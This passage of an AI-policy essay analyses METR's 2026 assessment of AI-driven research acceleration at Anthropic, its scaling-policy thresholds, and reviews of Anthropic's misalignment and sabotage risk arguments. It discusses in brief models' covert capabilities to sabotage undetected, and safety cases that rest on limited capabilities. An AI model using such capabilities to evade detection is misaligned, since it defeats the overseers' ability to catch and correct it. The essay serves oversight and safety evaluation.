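METR's assessment of research at Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows how much an outsider can learn about a developer's margin. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for more than eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR, which took no payment, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

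The policy threshold is two years of progress in one. Anthropic illustrates this with a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3x, for a total of 9x. At double that rate, one year would bring 9 × 9 = 81x. METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, which on the same baseline gives between about 17x and 729x in a year. The threshold falls within this 42-fold range.

METR's published measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. By that measure, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the upper part of that interval follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true figure has about a 40 percent chance of being above 2. Every tolerated crossing probability discussed so far is far below 40 percent, so a developer with this evidence should prepare as if it had crossed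 the threshold.

There are also reasons to think the true figure is lower. METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It said this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not hold for more complex work.

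Outsiders can't settle the matter because METR relied mainly on evidence other than the benchmark index, and Anthropic redacted most of that evidence. METR reports that the aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable motive, and METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't check whether they would have interpreted it differently.

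#### Total speed-up and the part caused by AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Attributing 80 percent of a twofold speed-up to AI on a logarithmic scale gives nearly the same result, 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

In version 3.4, the threshold of 2 applies to the total rate of progress, so the 1.7 does not show that Anthropic was still below it. A separate condition requires that automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. A total of 2 with 80 percent due to AI meets both conditions. A doubling that came almost entirely from buying more chips would not meet the second, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

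Researchers' productivity is a third quantity, and the numbers for it are much larger. Cotra estimates, using simple assumptions, that AI must make researchers about ten times as productive to double the overall rate of progress, because better algorithms are only one source of progress and researchers' labour is only one input to better algorithms. Anthropic's staff informally reported a multiplier of about twelve. Someone who compared that figure with the threshold of 2 would conclude that Anthropic had passed it long ago. An April clarification to the policy addressed this risk of confusion by specifying that the threshold refers to progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

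The measured speed-up also depends on the baseline. Version 3.0 compared progress with the average for 2018 to 2024, while version 3.4 uses the fastest rate that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly. That rate is normally above the average, so the newer threshold is harder to reach. However, METR's baseline runs to October 2025, and if AI was already speeding up progress by then, the baseline rate is too high and the true speed-up is larger than METR's figure.

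#### How Anthropic described its own margin

In August 2026, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said it was "plausible" that the factor had exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

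A speed-up of 1.97 is 1.5 percent below the threshold of 2, and the uncertainty in METR's own estimate is tens of percent. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a fair summary of the central estimate but left out the margin. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

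Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company applied to Opus 4, treated a threshold as passed unless the company could show otherwise, so a plausible case that the model had passed it would have been enough. Version 3.4 treats this threshold as passed if Anthropic determines that it has been. When the evidence is as uncertain as METR's, the two rules lead to opposite results, so a reviewer should find out who has to prove what before looking at any numbers.

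Adding safeguards without knowing whether they are needed would also be harder here than it was for Opus 4. For AI that can dramatically accelerate research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security that can withstand even attackers backed by leading states. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious research projects towards that security, but does not promise to achieve it regardless of what other companies do. A developer cannot switch on a safeguard that is still being researched, so it has a much stronger reason to know how capable its model is.

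Forecasters again underestimated this quantity. Less than three months before METR's report, the model that Lifland and colleagues use to forecast AI progress gave less than a 4 percent chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 or more by November, even with the settings of its most aggressive user. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The result did not surprise Mowshowitz, because Anthropic's own estimate about six weeks earlier had been at least 1.5. A developer relying on outside forecasts in August would have believed it had a wide margin when it may have had none.

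### A case that rests on limited capabilities

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed a different part of Anthropic's August report for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not remove anything.

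The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. This kind of argument can be sound, because a model that cannot carry out sabotage undetected is safe in that respect even if nobody understands its aims. According to version 3.4, an early case may "rely heavily on capability limitations". But the argument weakens with each more capable model, even if the safeguards and the model's aims stay the same. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

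Suppose such an argument holds until effective compute has grown another 8x. If effective compute grows 9x a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, the argument lasts more than eleven months. At double that exponential rate, or 81x a year, it lasts less than six. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, so at the faster rate the argument could stop holding before the next report appeared. A reviewer therefore needs to ask how soon the developer will test again and whether the argument will hold until then.

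Developers can state when their argument expires. When Anthropic argued in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, it extended the argument to future models, but only within a stated scope. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers that extension as well as the two models. Ideally, the scope would give a test score or time horizon above which the argument no longer applies, and a lower warning level that leaves the developer time to write a new argument. The developer also needs tests that current models still fail, because high scores end the argument. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research were already too easy, and that the company had become less sure of its "low" rating for that risk.

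A reviewer can also agree with a conclusion but reject the argument for it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed little risk through automated research, and found that the case did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then prepared an updated review and expected Anthropic to change the public version of its report to match. A weak argument for a correct conclusion is dangerous mainly because the developer may reuse it for the next model, when the conclusion may no longer be true.

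### Pauses and forecasts

The known pauses of 2026 mostly followed events or test results. OpenAI paused training twice and restricted internal work with Astra, each time in response to a model's behavior or testers' findings.

Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run is the closest to a pause based on a forecast, because its main reasons, security and alignment, matter more the stronger the company expects the next model to be. But Anthropic did not say it delayed the run because a forecast came too close to a stated threshold. The delay also followed a more general appeal by Amodei, who published an essay on 12 September urging AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

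No developer is publicly known to have stopped or shortened a run because its forecast left too little margin. A company might have done so privately, since it has little reason to announce a smaller run. Forecasts may also have rarely come close enough to a threshold to require it, although that seems unlikely for AI research capabilities at Anthropic in 2026. Until a developer publishes such a case, the claim that forecasts let companies stop in time is supported by accurate forecasts, but not by any known example of a company stopping because of one.
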